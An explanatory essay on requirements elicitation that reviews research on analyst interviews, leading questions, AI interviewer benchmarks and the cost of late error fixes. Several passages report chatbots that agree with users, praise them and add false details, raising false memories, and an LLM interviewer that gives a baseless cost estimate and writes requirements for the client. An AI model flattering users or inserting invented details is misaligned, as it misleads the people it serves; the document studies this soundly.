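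An AI agent can use task prompts without already knowing the client's business, but few people who want an export button will sit through a 35-minute interview. Two or three questions are more realistic, and one should probably be about when the exported file would be useless.

### When analysts think they have asked enough

Analysts can also miss a requirement by ending the interview too soon. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four stopping rules, which are rules of thumb for deciding that one has enough information. Any of them could lead an analyst to miss the client's auditor:

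- An analyst with a mental list stops when every item on it has an answer. If the list covers the file format, the columns and who may press the button, it never leads to a question about who will read the file.
- Under the rule of representational stability, the analyst stops when new answers no longer change their picture of the system. A wrong picture can be stable too, especially if the analyst asks only about its details.
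- With a difference threshold, the analyst stops when the latest answer adds too little to what they already knew. A dull answer about column widths could end the interview just before a useful question.
- With a magnitude threshold, the analyst stops when they feel that they know enough overall, and an overconfident analyst will feel this early.

To see which stopping rules analysts use, Pitts and Browne had experienced analysts question a user about an online grocery shop. The same person played the user every time, reading prepared answers from cards, so this user was never unsure, much like the simulated users in tests of AI agents. Pitts and Browne identified each analyst's stopping rule from a short questionnaire and recordings of the analysts thinking aloud.

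*Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) reports results for 54 practising analysts. Analysts who used some stopping rules gathered more requirements, and a more complete set, than analysts who used others. Experience also influenced which rule an analyst used. The researchers observed the rules rather than assigning them, so the result is hard to turn into advice. A good rule may improve interviews, or better interviewers may tend to use it.

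The second part of the 1998 design can better separate these explanations. After the analysts had finished, the researchers randomly assigned them to go over the task again with one of two sets of prompts. One group got who-and-what questions, and the other got prompts to imagine situations, ask for examples and look for counterarguments. The researchers wanted analysts to explore beyond the point where they had stopped under their own rule.

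The 1998 paper's abstract says that such prompts reduced premature stopping, but its results section says the analysis wasn't finished, so the abstract's claim can't count as evidence. *Generating users stories in groups with prompts* (Read et al.) cites a 2007 paper by Pitts and Browne as showing that prompts help in requirements elicitation. That fits the results for clients, who gave more detail in response to similar prompts.

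Coding agents also have to decide when they have asked enough, and a developer can give them a rule for stopping. A simple rule would be that when the agent thinks it is ready to build, it asks one more question that could prove it wrong. If it asked, "When would a spreadsheet of this screen not be what you need?", the user might answer, "At the end of the month, when the auditor wants everything."

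### Interviews against other techniques

Two reviews have pooled experiments like these to compare interviews with other ways of finding out what clients need. In 2006, Alan Davis and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found that structured interviews, in which the analyst prepares the questions, were among the most effective techniques. Asking people to think aloud seemed less effective, as did card sorting, in which clients sort cards labelled with the names of things into groups. Showing clients diagrams or other intermediate models during elicitation made no clear difference.

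In 2011 Oscar Dieste and Natalia Juristo extended this work to 30 studies. According to Jan, they too found interviews the most effective technique, though not always the most efficient, and found that structured interviews were better than unstructured ones.

These conclusions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The 30 studies Dieste and Juristo found covered 43 techniques, so few pairs of techniques can have been compared in more than a handful of experiments, and none of the studies is later than 2005. Many of the experiments that Davis and colleagues pooled had not been repeated.

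The experiments are also small. Rogich and Browne had 15 people per group, which was large for the field. Snell-Siddle cites a guideline that studies of this type usually have between 2 and 20 participants, because somebody has to transcribe every interview and classify every statement in it. Jan avoided that work by using a questionnaire, and could recruit more people because they were students on a course. However, students don't have the years of business experience that a client might forget or leave out.

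Jan cites research in which people filling in a questionnaire left out things an interviewer would have asked about, because they wrote as if the reader already knew their work. People may well write to an AI agent the same way. But Jan also notes that an interviewer can influence the answers, and you can't tell from the number of requirements whether this has happened.

### How a question can plant a false requirement

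Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a question can change what people report about the past. In one experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on whether the question said the cars had "hit" each other or used a more violent verb.

False information in a question can also end up in the answer to a later one, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. With the client who wants an export button, it might happen like this:

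1. The auditor tells the client that she needs the figures for each month.
2. Some time later, an analyst who has misunderstood asks, "Which day should we send her the weekly file?"
3. The client thinks about the day, because that is what the question is about, and says "Friday."
4. When the analyst later asks what the auditor needs, the client says that she needs a weekly file.

The analyst now has a requirement in the client's own words, and no reason to doubt it.

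Appan and Browne (2012) tested whether false information from an analyst affects the requirements that people later give. Most research on this effect uses films or stories, but they used facts and beliefs that people had from their own experience in a business setting. The false information made the requirements less accurate, and the effect was stronger in interviews than in surveys. Appan and Browne had predicted this difference because an interview is a social situation.

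So interviews, the most effective way to get information in the pooled reviews, are also where an analyst's mistakes do more damage. This is a problem for anyone who checks a request by rephrasing it. A client who remembers the facts well will correct a mistake, as Taylor's man with the contact terminals did, but one with a vague memory may accept the analyst's version and later repeat it.

The analyst's next step depends on whether the client has really forgotten the truth. *The misinformation effect* (2026), an online replication of a classic experiment by Loftus and colleagues, found a robust effect that was partly due to people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Most of the rest was probably due to people having only one version of the detail in memory, or to the new version blocking the old one. If the client is only being agreeable, a neutral question or a different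 interviewer may still get the right answer. If the client remembers the wrong detail, asking again won't help, and somebody has to check the auditor's e-mail.

### Chatbots that ask leading questions

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested the effect with chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

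Some people answered these questions in an online form, and others answered them in a chat with a fixed script. For a third group, a language model replied to each answer, under instructions to agree with it and reinforce it. If someone said yes to the camera, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. The fourth group went straight to the memory test. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true:

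| | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Even in a form, the misleading questions doubled the share of false memories. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could easily be chance, so putting a leading question in a chat window doesn't seem to make its effect much worse. The effect was worse when the chatbot agreed with people, and people in that group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had seen no misleading questions.

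After a week, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 26 to 16 percentage points, because people who had never talked to a chatbot made more mistakes too. They may have forgotten details, or the first memory test may have suggested false ones to them.

The experiment tested only one way of using a language model. The researchers told the chatbot to agree with everyone and wrote the misleading questions themselves. An agent with better instructions wouldn't mislead users on purpose, but one that has misunderstood a request will do so by accident, and many chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user says.

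In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 180 people, using chatbots that slipped small false details into the conversation, which again increased false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* points out some limits. The participants had read a single article unrelated to their own lives, and the researchers tested their memory immediately. People who know their own business and can check their records should be harder to mislead, although Appan and Browne found the effect with business knowledge too.

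A chatbot's questions can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some witnesses to a mock event gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, some gave one to a person, and some gave none. A week later, an interviewer questioned all of them face to face. Those who had given a first account to either the chatbot or a person remembered more and made fewer mistakes than those who had given none. This suggests that an agent should ask the client early on to describe what the auditor said, before it offers any ideas of its own.

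### Options marked as recommended

When an AI agent offers ready-made options, it often marks one as recommended. It might ask how often to create the auditor's file and offer "weekly (recommended)" or "daily". Offering only these two implies that one of them is right, and the label adds the agent's authority to "weekly". If the client chooses "weekly" and the agent calls that a good choice, the exchange looks a lot like the one with the agreeable chatbot.

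None of these experiments tested recommended options, so the comparison is an inference. The risk probably depends on the subject of the question. If the agent recommends a file format, the client may have no opinion on it and the agent may well know more, so the recommendation saves time and there is no memory to distort. If the agent asks what the auditor requested, the answer is a fact about the client's world, and the agent has no basis for recommending one.

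For questions like that, the agent can ask first and show options afterwards only if it needs them. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* similarly recommends that interviewers of children use questions such as "Tell me what happened" over "Did he touch the girl?", because earlier research found that suggestive questions can lead to false memories. If the agent shows options, one should let the client say they aren't sure and will check.

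An agent also has a complete record of the conversation, which a human analyst usually lacks. Before it builds anything, it can check whether the client brought up the weekly file or only agreed to it. If the word "weekly" first appeared in one of the agent's questions, the agent should look for it in the auditor's e-mails before treating it as a requirement.

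## Interview mistakes of student analysts and of language models

Beginners who interview a client usually make more obvious mistakes than planting a false requirement in the client's memory. For example, they ask questions the client can't understand. *Learning from Mistakes* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2018) lists these mistakes, and other researchers have since used the list to judge language models.

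### What students get wrong

The list comes from a course at the University of Technology Sydney, where 110 master's students formed 28 teams. Each team read a one-page description of a business and then had 15 minutes to interview its owner, played by a researcher. A second researcher watched, and two reviewers listened to the recordings afterwards. Between them they noticed 34 different mistakes, which they sorted into seven categories:

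- wording, such as vague or technical questions
- questions the team should have asked but didn't
- the order of the questions, including how the interview opens and ends
- communication skills, such as listening
- the analyst's behaviour, such as rushing or overconfidence
- dealings with the customer, such as interrupting
- teamwork and planning

Vague questions were the most common mistake, made by 21 of the 28 teams. Nineteen teams ended without summarising what they had learned, and 16 started asking questions without first putting the owner at ease. Twelve didn't find out who else they should talk to. A team that makes this last mistake could interview the client who wants an export button and not learn that there is also an auditor.

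One of the vague questions was "What are your expectations?" It is open, but it helps the owner as little as the who-and-what questions in Browne's experiments. Another team asked about the "minimum viable product", a software term for the smallest version worth releasing, and the owner had to ask what it meant.

The minutes that teams wrote after the interviews show some effects of these mistakes. One team recorded the question "what do you think is the better performance", followed by an answer about letting customers track their requests online. The answer has nothing to do with performance, and the team doesn't seem to have noticed.

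These students had attended lectures and a practice workshop, and their teachers had shown them a list of common interview mistakes.

Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, in *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2019), then checked whether students improve with practice. A new class of 138 students did three interviews each, a week apart, with feedback in between. Reviewers scored all three interviews from nine teams against the list, without knowing which interview they were hearing. The teams got somewhat better at listening and at keeping up a natural conversation, but not at wording questions, and they left out more of the expected questions in the third interview than in the first.

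Bano and colleagues suggest that students could find general questions for the first interview on the internet, while the later ones required questions specific to the business. That seems likely, but the list may also be part of the reason. The researchers had compiled it from first interviews with a business owner, and in later interviews the students met other people, such as a technical expert. A team may have lost points for sensibly not repeating its questions about business goals.

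The students' marks are a larger reason to doubt the list. Of the nine teams, three had received high marks for their final requirements document, three average and three low. Bano and colleagues found no clear correlation between these marks and the number of interview mistakes. Nine teams are too few to rule out a correlation, but the study gives no evidence that teams with fewer mistakes learned more about what the client needed.

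### Ambiguity and tacit knowledge

Clients know a lot that they never tell the analyst. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) examines this in 34 interviews between customers and analysts. It defines tacit knowledge broadly as anything the customer knows but doesn't pass on, for whatever reason. The client with the auditor might not mention that the auditor rejects any file without invoice numbers, because everyone in the office knows it.

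Ferrari and colleagues found that ambiguity often helped analysts discover tacit knowledge, although analysts usually think of it as an obstacle. Suppose a client says that an export should contain "monthly figures". This could mean one total for each month or a full list of transactions, sent monthly. An analyst who notices the ambiguity asks which it is, and the client explains that the auditor checks every invoice against the bank statement. The analyst now knows something about the auditor's work, which is more useful than just knowing which meaning the client intended.

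An analyst who doesn't notice the ambiguity will assume one of the meanings. If the assumption is wrong, the team builds the wrong file. If it is right, the file may still lack invoice numbers, because the client never had a reason to explain what the auditor does. So an analyst who is good at guessing what people mean can miss something that a slightly confused one would have learned by asking. Language models are very good at guessing what people mean, so this may be a particular risk for them.

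Analysts often don't notice ambiguities in their interviews. In *Interview Review* (2017), a preliminary study by Ferrari and others, reviewers checked interviews for ambiguities and, in 46 percent of cases, found ones that the analyst had missed. An AI agent could also reread its own conversation for ambiguities.

Bano and colleagues tried a version of this with their second class. The students searched their minutes for ambiguous answers and turned these into questions for the next interview. The researchers considered this very effective and reported that it reduced vague questions. But every team did it, so there was no comparison group, and the overall scores for wording did not rise.

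Bano and colleagues write that a closing summary often prompts the client to explain more, so the 19 missing summaries are a more serious mistake than they seem.

### Does experience help?

In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2016) tested whether analysts find out more when they already know the client's field. They ran an experiment, then repeated it with the same people and different fields. Knowing the field had a small but statistically significant effect. Interview experience, general training in requirements work and the person being interviewed all had large effects.

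Experience doesn't always help, though. One student in the first Sydney class had worked as a business analyst. He relied on his experience instead of planning with his team, and the team made more mistakes than it might have because he was overconfident and intimidated the customer. This is only one case, but Bano and colleagues cite a similar concern from earlier research. Knowing the client's field helps analysts prepare better questions and use the right words, but it can also convince them that they know the answers better than the client does.

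A language model's training data covers accounting extensively but includes nothing about this client's auditor. If the results for human analysts also apply to models, this general knowledge will help a little. It may also make the model less likely to ask questions, because it can always fill a gap by assuming the client does what most companies do.

Because the interviewee has a large effect on what an analyst learns, a researcher comparing analysts needs many clients, or the same client every time. Otherwise, if one analyst interviews a talkative client and another interviews a shy one, the difference in what they learn may have little to do with their questions.

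### A chatbot as the interviewer

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, carry out whole interviews. They tested it with two sets of instructions. The short set told the chatbot, in three sentences, to "bombard" the client with questions but ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The long set described an interview in five steps and explained how to behave. They had improved the long set over several rounds by checking trial interviews for mistakes from the Sydney list.

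Korn and colleagues also tried training an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on transcripts of 50 interviews by students. The trained model asked unclear questions, lost track of the purpose of the interview and once switched to another language. A version trained on only the ten best interviews did better than those trained on the larger set, but still worse than GPT-4o with three sentences of instructions. Korn and colleagues blame the quality of the transcripts, which came from beginners, though the use of an older model may also have contributed.

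In the main test, students played the client in 33 typed interviews with a chatbot, as either the owner of a hair and nail salon that needed an appointment system or the head of a ski company with three resorts. They rated the interviews for mistakes from the list, leaving out those that a chatbot can't make, such as mumbling. For comparison, Korn and colleagues used ratings of 18 interviews conducted by students who had received training based on the same mistakes.

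The chatbot and the trained students made about the same number of mistakes. The chatbot was better at summarising and at asking which features mattered most, and raters thought it communicated slightly better. The comparison is rough because the human interviews were spoken and came from a different study with different raters. It also doesn't show how the chatbot compares with an experienced analyst.

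The long instructions did better on mistakes. In 64 percent of their ratings, raters disagreed that a given mistake had occurred, compared with 59 percent for the short instructions. This is hardly surprising, since Korn and colleagues used the same list of mistakes to write the long instructions and to judge the result.

They also checked how many of the client's requirements the chatbot found. The ski company had 12 and the salon had 8, all taken from the descriptions the students had read. With the short instructions, the chatbot found 61 percent completely and another 13 percent in part. It found fewer with the long instructions, and in the salon interviews it never found two of the eight. The difference in results between the two sets of instructions was not statistically significant.

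The instructions that reduced the listed mistakes didn't help the chatbot find more requirements, and the Sydney teams that made fewer mistakes didn't clearly get better marks. Perhaps the list mostly measures whether an interview sounds professional. An interviewer can open politely, ask clear questions and summarise at the end without asking about the auditor.

The short instructions may have worked at least as well because they led the chatbot to ask fewer general questions. Korn and colleagues sorted the questions by how much they depended on the conversation. With the short instructions, 60 percent built on something the client had said or introduced a new idea, compared with 43 percent with the long ones. The rest were general questions, some with the name of a feature filled in, like those on a form. Telling the chatbot how to run an interview seems to have made it more like an analyst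 reading from a script, which reviewers in Sydney had criticised in some of the students.

The chatbot found 74 percent of the requirements at least in part, but Korn and colleagues didn't count how many the human interviewers found, so the two can't be compared on this measure. The chatbot would probably also have found fewer with real clients, because the students had just read a description containing every requirement and so knew the answers better than a real client would. One student did say they would have to check with the team what the existing software was called, as real clients often do.

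### Choosing the next question

An interviewer has only a few seconds to think of a probing question while the client is still talking. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, tested whether GPT-4o could help. (They call any further question during an interview a "follow-up question".)

Shen and colleagues started with 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The interviewers were four students with at least two years' experience as software engineers, and the people they interviewed talked about their own lives. Of the 146 questions the researchers analysed, 71 made sense without anything the person had said before, so the interviewers could have written nearly half of them in advance.

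Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the conversation up to each of 20 points in these interviews and asked it for the next question. People recruited online then rated either GPT-4o's questions or the ones the interviewers had asked. GPT-4o's questions scored slightly higher for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer was likely to be, but all three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

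In the next experiment, an analyst checked 30 of the interviewers' questions for 14 kinds of mistake, which Shen and colleagues had drawn from the Sydney list and other research. Whenever she or he found a mistake, the analyst wrote a better question that avoided it, and GPT-4o did the same task separately. Raters then saw 128 pairs of these new questions, without knowing who had written which, and picked the one that better avoided the mistake. They chose GPT-4o's question 87 times, or 68 percent. (The article also puts the chance that GPT-4o writes the better question at 93.5 percent, but the formula it gives works out at 73 percent, which fits the raw result much better.)

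The raters also found GPT-4o's questions more relevant, clearer and more informative, and this time the difference was statistically significant. So GPT-4o wrote better questions than the analyst when both had a specific mistake to avoid. But the analyst had not been at the interviews and had to write new questions for 177 mistakes, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have made some of the questions worse.

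The 177 mistakes come to about six per question, although the interviewers had experience and training. The analyst judged that they failed to consider alternatives in all 30 questions. This result has more to do with the list of mistakes than with the interviewers, because a single question can hardly clarify a remark, look for alternatives and bring out tacit knowledge while staying short and sticking to one kind of requirement.

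When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, only one of its 30 questions did so, but 28 avoided at least 11. GPT-4o checked the questions itself, so the true figures may be lower. An agent's developer would probably do better to name one or two mistakes that matter for the next question in the prompt than to paste in the whole list.

All these experiments measured how good the questions looked. Nobody asked the interviewees GPT-4o's questions, so we don't know how they would have answered. Raters might prefer a polished question about apartment prices to a clumsy one that would have led an interviewee to talk about a landlord who kept the deposit.

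### Scoring an interview automatically

In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured what models find out, using far more cases than would be practical in a study with human clients. They rewrote 101 detailed descriptions of websites as short requests that kept the main functions and left out the details. The missing details became 632 implicit requirements, about six for each website, covering how people use the site, what it contains and how it looks.

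A language model then interviews a simulated user, and a third model acts as the evaluator. Each turn works like this:

1. The interviewer asks exactly one question or ends the interview. It has at most 20 turns.
2. The evaluator compares the question with the implicit requirements that the interviewer hasn't found yet, and decides whether it is about one of them.
3. If it is, the simulated user reveals that requirement in one to three sentences. If not, the simulated user replies politely that it doesn't mind either way.

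One of their examples is a client who wants a website for searching for stocks and generating reports. The rest of this case is imagined. Suppose there are four implicit requirements: users search by company name, a report shows five years of prices, users can download it as a PDF, and the pages are white with dark blue buttons. An interviewer asks five questions and stops:

| Question | Matches a requirement? | Credit |
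|---|---|---|
| Who will use the site? | No | 0 |
| How should people search for a stock? | Yes | 0.63 |
| Which stock exchanges should it cover? | No | 0 |
| Will users need an account? | No | 0 |
| What should a report show? | Yes | 0.39 |

The interviewer has found two of the four requirements, so its coverage is 0.5. A second score is higher when the interviewer finds them early. A successful question in position *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 for the first question, 0.63 for the second and 0.39 for the fifth. Here the second and fifth questions succeeded, so the total is 1.02. A perfect interviewer would have found all four requirements with the first four questions, for a total of 2.56, so the score is 1.02 divided by 2.56, or 0.40. If the two successful questions had come first, the score would have been 0.64.

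Jin and colleagues tested seven models in two ways. The models either asked their questions directly or reasoned step by step before each one:

| Model | Average turns (direct) | Requirements found (direct) | Requirements found (with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 14% |
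| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 7% |

Even the best model found less than a third of the missing requirements. Some models asked too few questions to do well, because each question can reveal only one requirement and there were about six to find. But GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and still found only 13 percent of the requirements, so asking more questions isn't enough.

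Reasoning first raised every model's second score but didn't reliably help the models find more requirements. Jin and colleagues conclude that models often ask their useful questions late. The low scores don't quite prove this, because the score also falls when a model misses requirements altogether. A model that found one of six requirements with its first question and none with the next four would score only 0.34, even though it found that one as early as possible.

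No model found more than about 1 percent of the requirements about how the site should look, although these were a substantial share of the total. DeepSeek found nearly half of the other two kinds. Models may default to choosing the colours themselves, which is often reasonable, since a client can see at once if a colour is wrong. Adding a sentence to the instructions might be enough to change this, since GPT-4o gave better summaries when Korn and colleagues told it to summarise.

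Models also did badly on online shops, where they found an average of 5 percent, compared with 27 percent for dashboards (pages of charts and figures). Jin and colleagues think dashboards have a clearer structure. Familiarity with shops may also have hurt the models' results. A model that has read about thousands of shops can produce many standard questions about payment and delivery, but it's possible that none of them are on this client's list.

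### How far the automatic scores can be trusted

The simulated user is less realistic than it seems. To check it, Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with what they call real users and compared the answers. Fifteen of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about a ski company, the same numbers as in Korn and colleagues' study, so the real users were almost certainly students playing a role. The simulated user agreed with them fairly well about when to reveal a requirement (Cohen's kappa = 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but this only shows that it behaves like students playing clients, not like actual clients.

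The scoring also gives little credit for the questions that Taylor's librarians valued most. The simulated user has only a list of details that somebody removed from a longer description. "What will you use the reports for?" would probably match nothing on that list, and the simulated user would reply that it has no preference. A real client might explain that the reports are for an investment club whose members are nearly all over seventy, which would settle the text size and several other details.

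For the same reason, none of the 101 requests is likely to be for the wrong thing. The client actually wants a stock website and the interviewer only has to fill in the details, so a model could score well here and still build the useless export button.

Jin and colleagues report that models mostly probe for new information and seldom clarify what the user has already said, but this result needs caution too. They classify 437 of GPT-5.2's questions in the direct test, while 20 turns in each of 101 interviews would come to about 2,000. The article doesn't explain what happened to the rest.

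The low coverage is harder to dismiss. The models missed most of the details deleted from the descriptions, which should be easier to discover than a confused client's needs. Newer models may do better, and so may these seven with better instructions, since Jin and colleagues gave them all the same prompt.

### Old mistakes and new ones

Language models largely avoid many of the students' mistakes, such as giggling from embarrassment, arriving late or talking over a teammate. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid jargon, technical questions and questions that didn't suit the person, it avoided them every time by its own count. A developer can also correct some of a model's habits immediately by adding an instruction, whereas the Sydney students still left out the summary in their third interview.

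Like the students, models still leave out important questions. In Shen and colleagues' test with all 14 mistakes, GPT-4o failed to consider alternatives in 73 percent of its questions, by far its worst result. The Sydney students also had more trouble with what to ask than with how to behave. But a nervous student who reads questions from a sheet of paper looks like a beginner, so the client may volunteer more or ask for somebody senior. A model's fluent questions don't warn the client that it may be leaving something out.

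Other mistakes are new, or at least much more common in models. Korn and colleagues' chatbot kept asking several questions at once, a mistake the Sydney list doesn't cover. Even after they told it to stop, it asked in one message how many staff would use the system, what their jobs were, whether they needed different levels of access and, if so, which. A client may answer the first few questions in such a message and never return to the rest.

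In another interview, a client asked what the project would cost, and the chatbot gave a baseless estimate. It also asked one person for an e-mail address to arrange a follow-up meeting that nobody had planned. When clients seemed bored or short of time, it ended the interview quickly, without summarizing or asking who else to talk to. A human analyst might also end early out of politeness, but would probably call back the next day.

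The chatbot also answered its own questions too readily. It asked one client to describe, step by step, how a customer would make a booking. The client wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote the whole description, starting with the home page. If the client then agrees, the chatbot's invention becomes a requirement, much as a leading question can introduce one. The chatbot could have asked how customers currently book, which a real owner would know, although a student playing the owner might have had to make it up.

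## Is it cheaper to ask first or to build and correct?

An interview takes both the client's and the analyst's time, so it is worth holding only if it prevents something more expensive. Software engineers have long assumed that it does. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm published a curve showing that an error costs more to fix at each later stage of a project. On large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery.

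A misunderstanding plausibly takes less work to fix before anything is built. An analyst who writes "weekly" where the client said "monthly" can correct the word in a second. Once a team has built the weekly file, someone has to change the code, the tests and the user instructions.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Boehm's figures came from large systems at four American companies, IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, in the 1970s. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) looked for other evidence and traced nearly every claim it found to Boehm's book or his related work. Only nine sources, including Boehm's original four, used data from real projects, and often nobody could check the underlying numbers any more.

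The little evidence available was mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that errors on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but gave no data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain less serious errors took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in the project.

Some of the other support is barely evidence. Menzies and colleagues checked a published list of nine supposed studies of the effect and found that four were made-up examples and only one, Boehm's book, used real project data. A popular chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" seems to come from course notes, according to a Slashdot story.

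Boehm had already softened the claim himself. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. Good design lowers the ratio even on large systems, because it confines most corrections to one small part of the program. Boehm and Basili still estimated that projects spent 40 to 50 percent of their effort on avoidable rework.

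### The test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged how many minutes they worked on each task, at what stage each error entered the project and at what stage somebody removed it. To get the time per error, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of errors it uncovered. The table shows some of the results for errors that entered with the requirements:

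| Stage at which the team removed the error | Median minutes | Nine in ten took no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (one part at a time) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (parts combined) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The median fixing time roughly doubles between the first and last rows, whereas on Boehm's curve for large systems it would grow dozens of times over. None of the differences in this table was statistically significant, and Menzies and colleagues concluded that the data showed no sign of the effect. That is slightly too strong, because fixing times varied so much that their test could have missed a real doubling. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, an analysis of 7,000 errors from one project, finds a slow rise. Fixing time grew roughly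 with the square root of the number of stages between the mistake and its discovery, so an error found after four stages took about twice as long to fix as one found after one.

The test's main gap is that its data end at delivery, while Boehm and Basili's ratio is about what happens afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep rises before delivery, which should have shown up in the data. This is a good argument against the old curve, but it doesn't cover errors like the one in the auditor's file, which can pass every test and be discovered only after delivery.

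The projects were also fairly small, with a median of six people working for two months. All of them used the same method, in which developers review their work at every stage. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the steep curve may have held only in the days of punched cards, or may hold only for very large systems. Boehm and Basili would expect a ratio of only about 5 for small projects, so the two sides don't disagree much about them.

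### Teams that specified and teams that built

Boehm also helped run one of the few experiments that compare planning with building. In 1982 Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had seven teams of students in Los Angeles write the same program in ten weeks. It was an interactive version of Boehm's own method for estimating what software will cost. Four teams had to write a requirements specification and a design specification first. The other three had to build a prototype, a rough working version, by the halfway point and try it out. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages, with quality scored from 0 to 10:

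| Teams | Program instructions | Hours of work | Functionality | Robustness | Ease of use | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 3,391 | 584 | 6.08 | 5.13 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| Prototyping | 2,064 | 325 | 4.78 | 3.89 | 4.67 | 4.89 |

The prototyping teams did 44 percent less work than the specifying teams, and their four scores add up to almost the same total, about 18 out of 40. Their programs were easier to use but did less and were more likely to crash. Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, explain part of the difference in size. A specifying team happily accepted a new feature because it only meant another sentence in the document. A prototyping team had a better idea of the work involved and added the feature only if there was time.

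Prototyping probably deserves less credit than the table suggests. The prototyping teams averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the others. They were also smaller, and based on the team sizes that Kwan and Berry give, they used about a third fewer hours per person.

The experiment is also weak evidence about clarifying questions, because nobody had to find out what a client wanted. The teams took the calculations from Boehm's book and designed the rest themselves. A specification takes weeks to write, so building can be less work than specifying and still be more work than asking one question.

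In 1990, Mathiassen and colleagues had two Danish teams write the same program using a mixture of specifications and prototypes. These teams scored an average of 28 out of 40, but they worked longer, had better computers and took fewer other courses. Kwan and Berry summarise a questionnaire study of 29 company projects, in which those with early prototypes tended to have higher productivity and fewer defects. The companies had chosen their own methods, so perhaps the better-run ones built more prototypes.

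### Clients who have to see it first

The prototyping teams did best on ease of use and ease of learning, which are hard to ask about because few people can say whether a menu will annoy them until they have used it. Mathiassen and colleagues distinguish complexity, where developers have a lot of information to sort out, from uncertainty, where the information they need is missing or unreliable. A specification helps to organise what the client has already said, while trying out a prototype can produce information that nobody had before. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) likewise recommends prototypes for requirements that people can't express or haven't yet worked out.

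The draft can be a user's manual instead of a program. Kwan and Berry describe a student, Lihua Ou, who was writing a drawing program for Berry. He made her write the manual first, and it went through eleven versions, some with extensive changes because the two had misunderstood each other. This took nearly five months instead of the planned two, but coding and testing went so quickly that she still finished on time. Berry was an unusually well-prepared client, since he had already used earlier prototypes.

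Seeing a draft may also give people wishes they didn't have before. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) includes a questionnaire that asks users whether they already had something in mind or got the idea from seeing it. It also asks whether they wanted anything different but never said so, and users who choose "not worth the effort" as the reason have noticed a fault in the draft and left it uncorrected.

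Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly by giving AI agents the same requests and having half ask first and half show a draft. Such an experiment would need real clients, because simulated users tend not to object to errors.

### A rule for when to ask

Even without that experiment, we can work out what the choice depends on by adapting the calculation for the librarian's half-minute question. Here *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *d* is the chance that the answer to a question prevents the error, and *c* is the loss from asking, including delay and interruption. *R*, the loss from the error, replaces the time lost on a wrong search.

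An agent that builds at once can expect to lose *p* × *R*. An agent that asks always pays *c*, and it still makes the error if the guess was wrong and the answer didn't help. Its expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *R*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *R* > *c*

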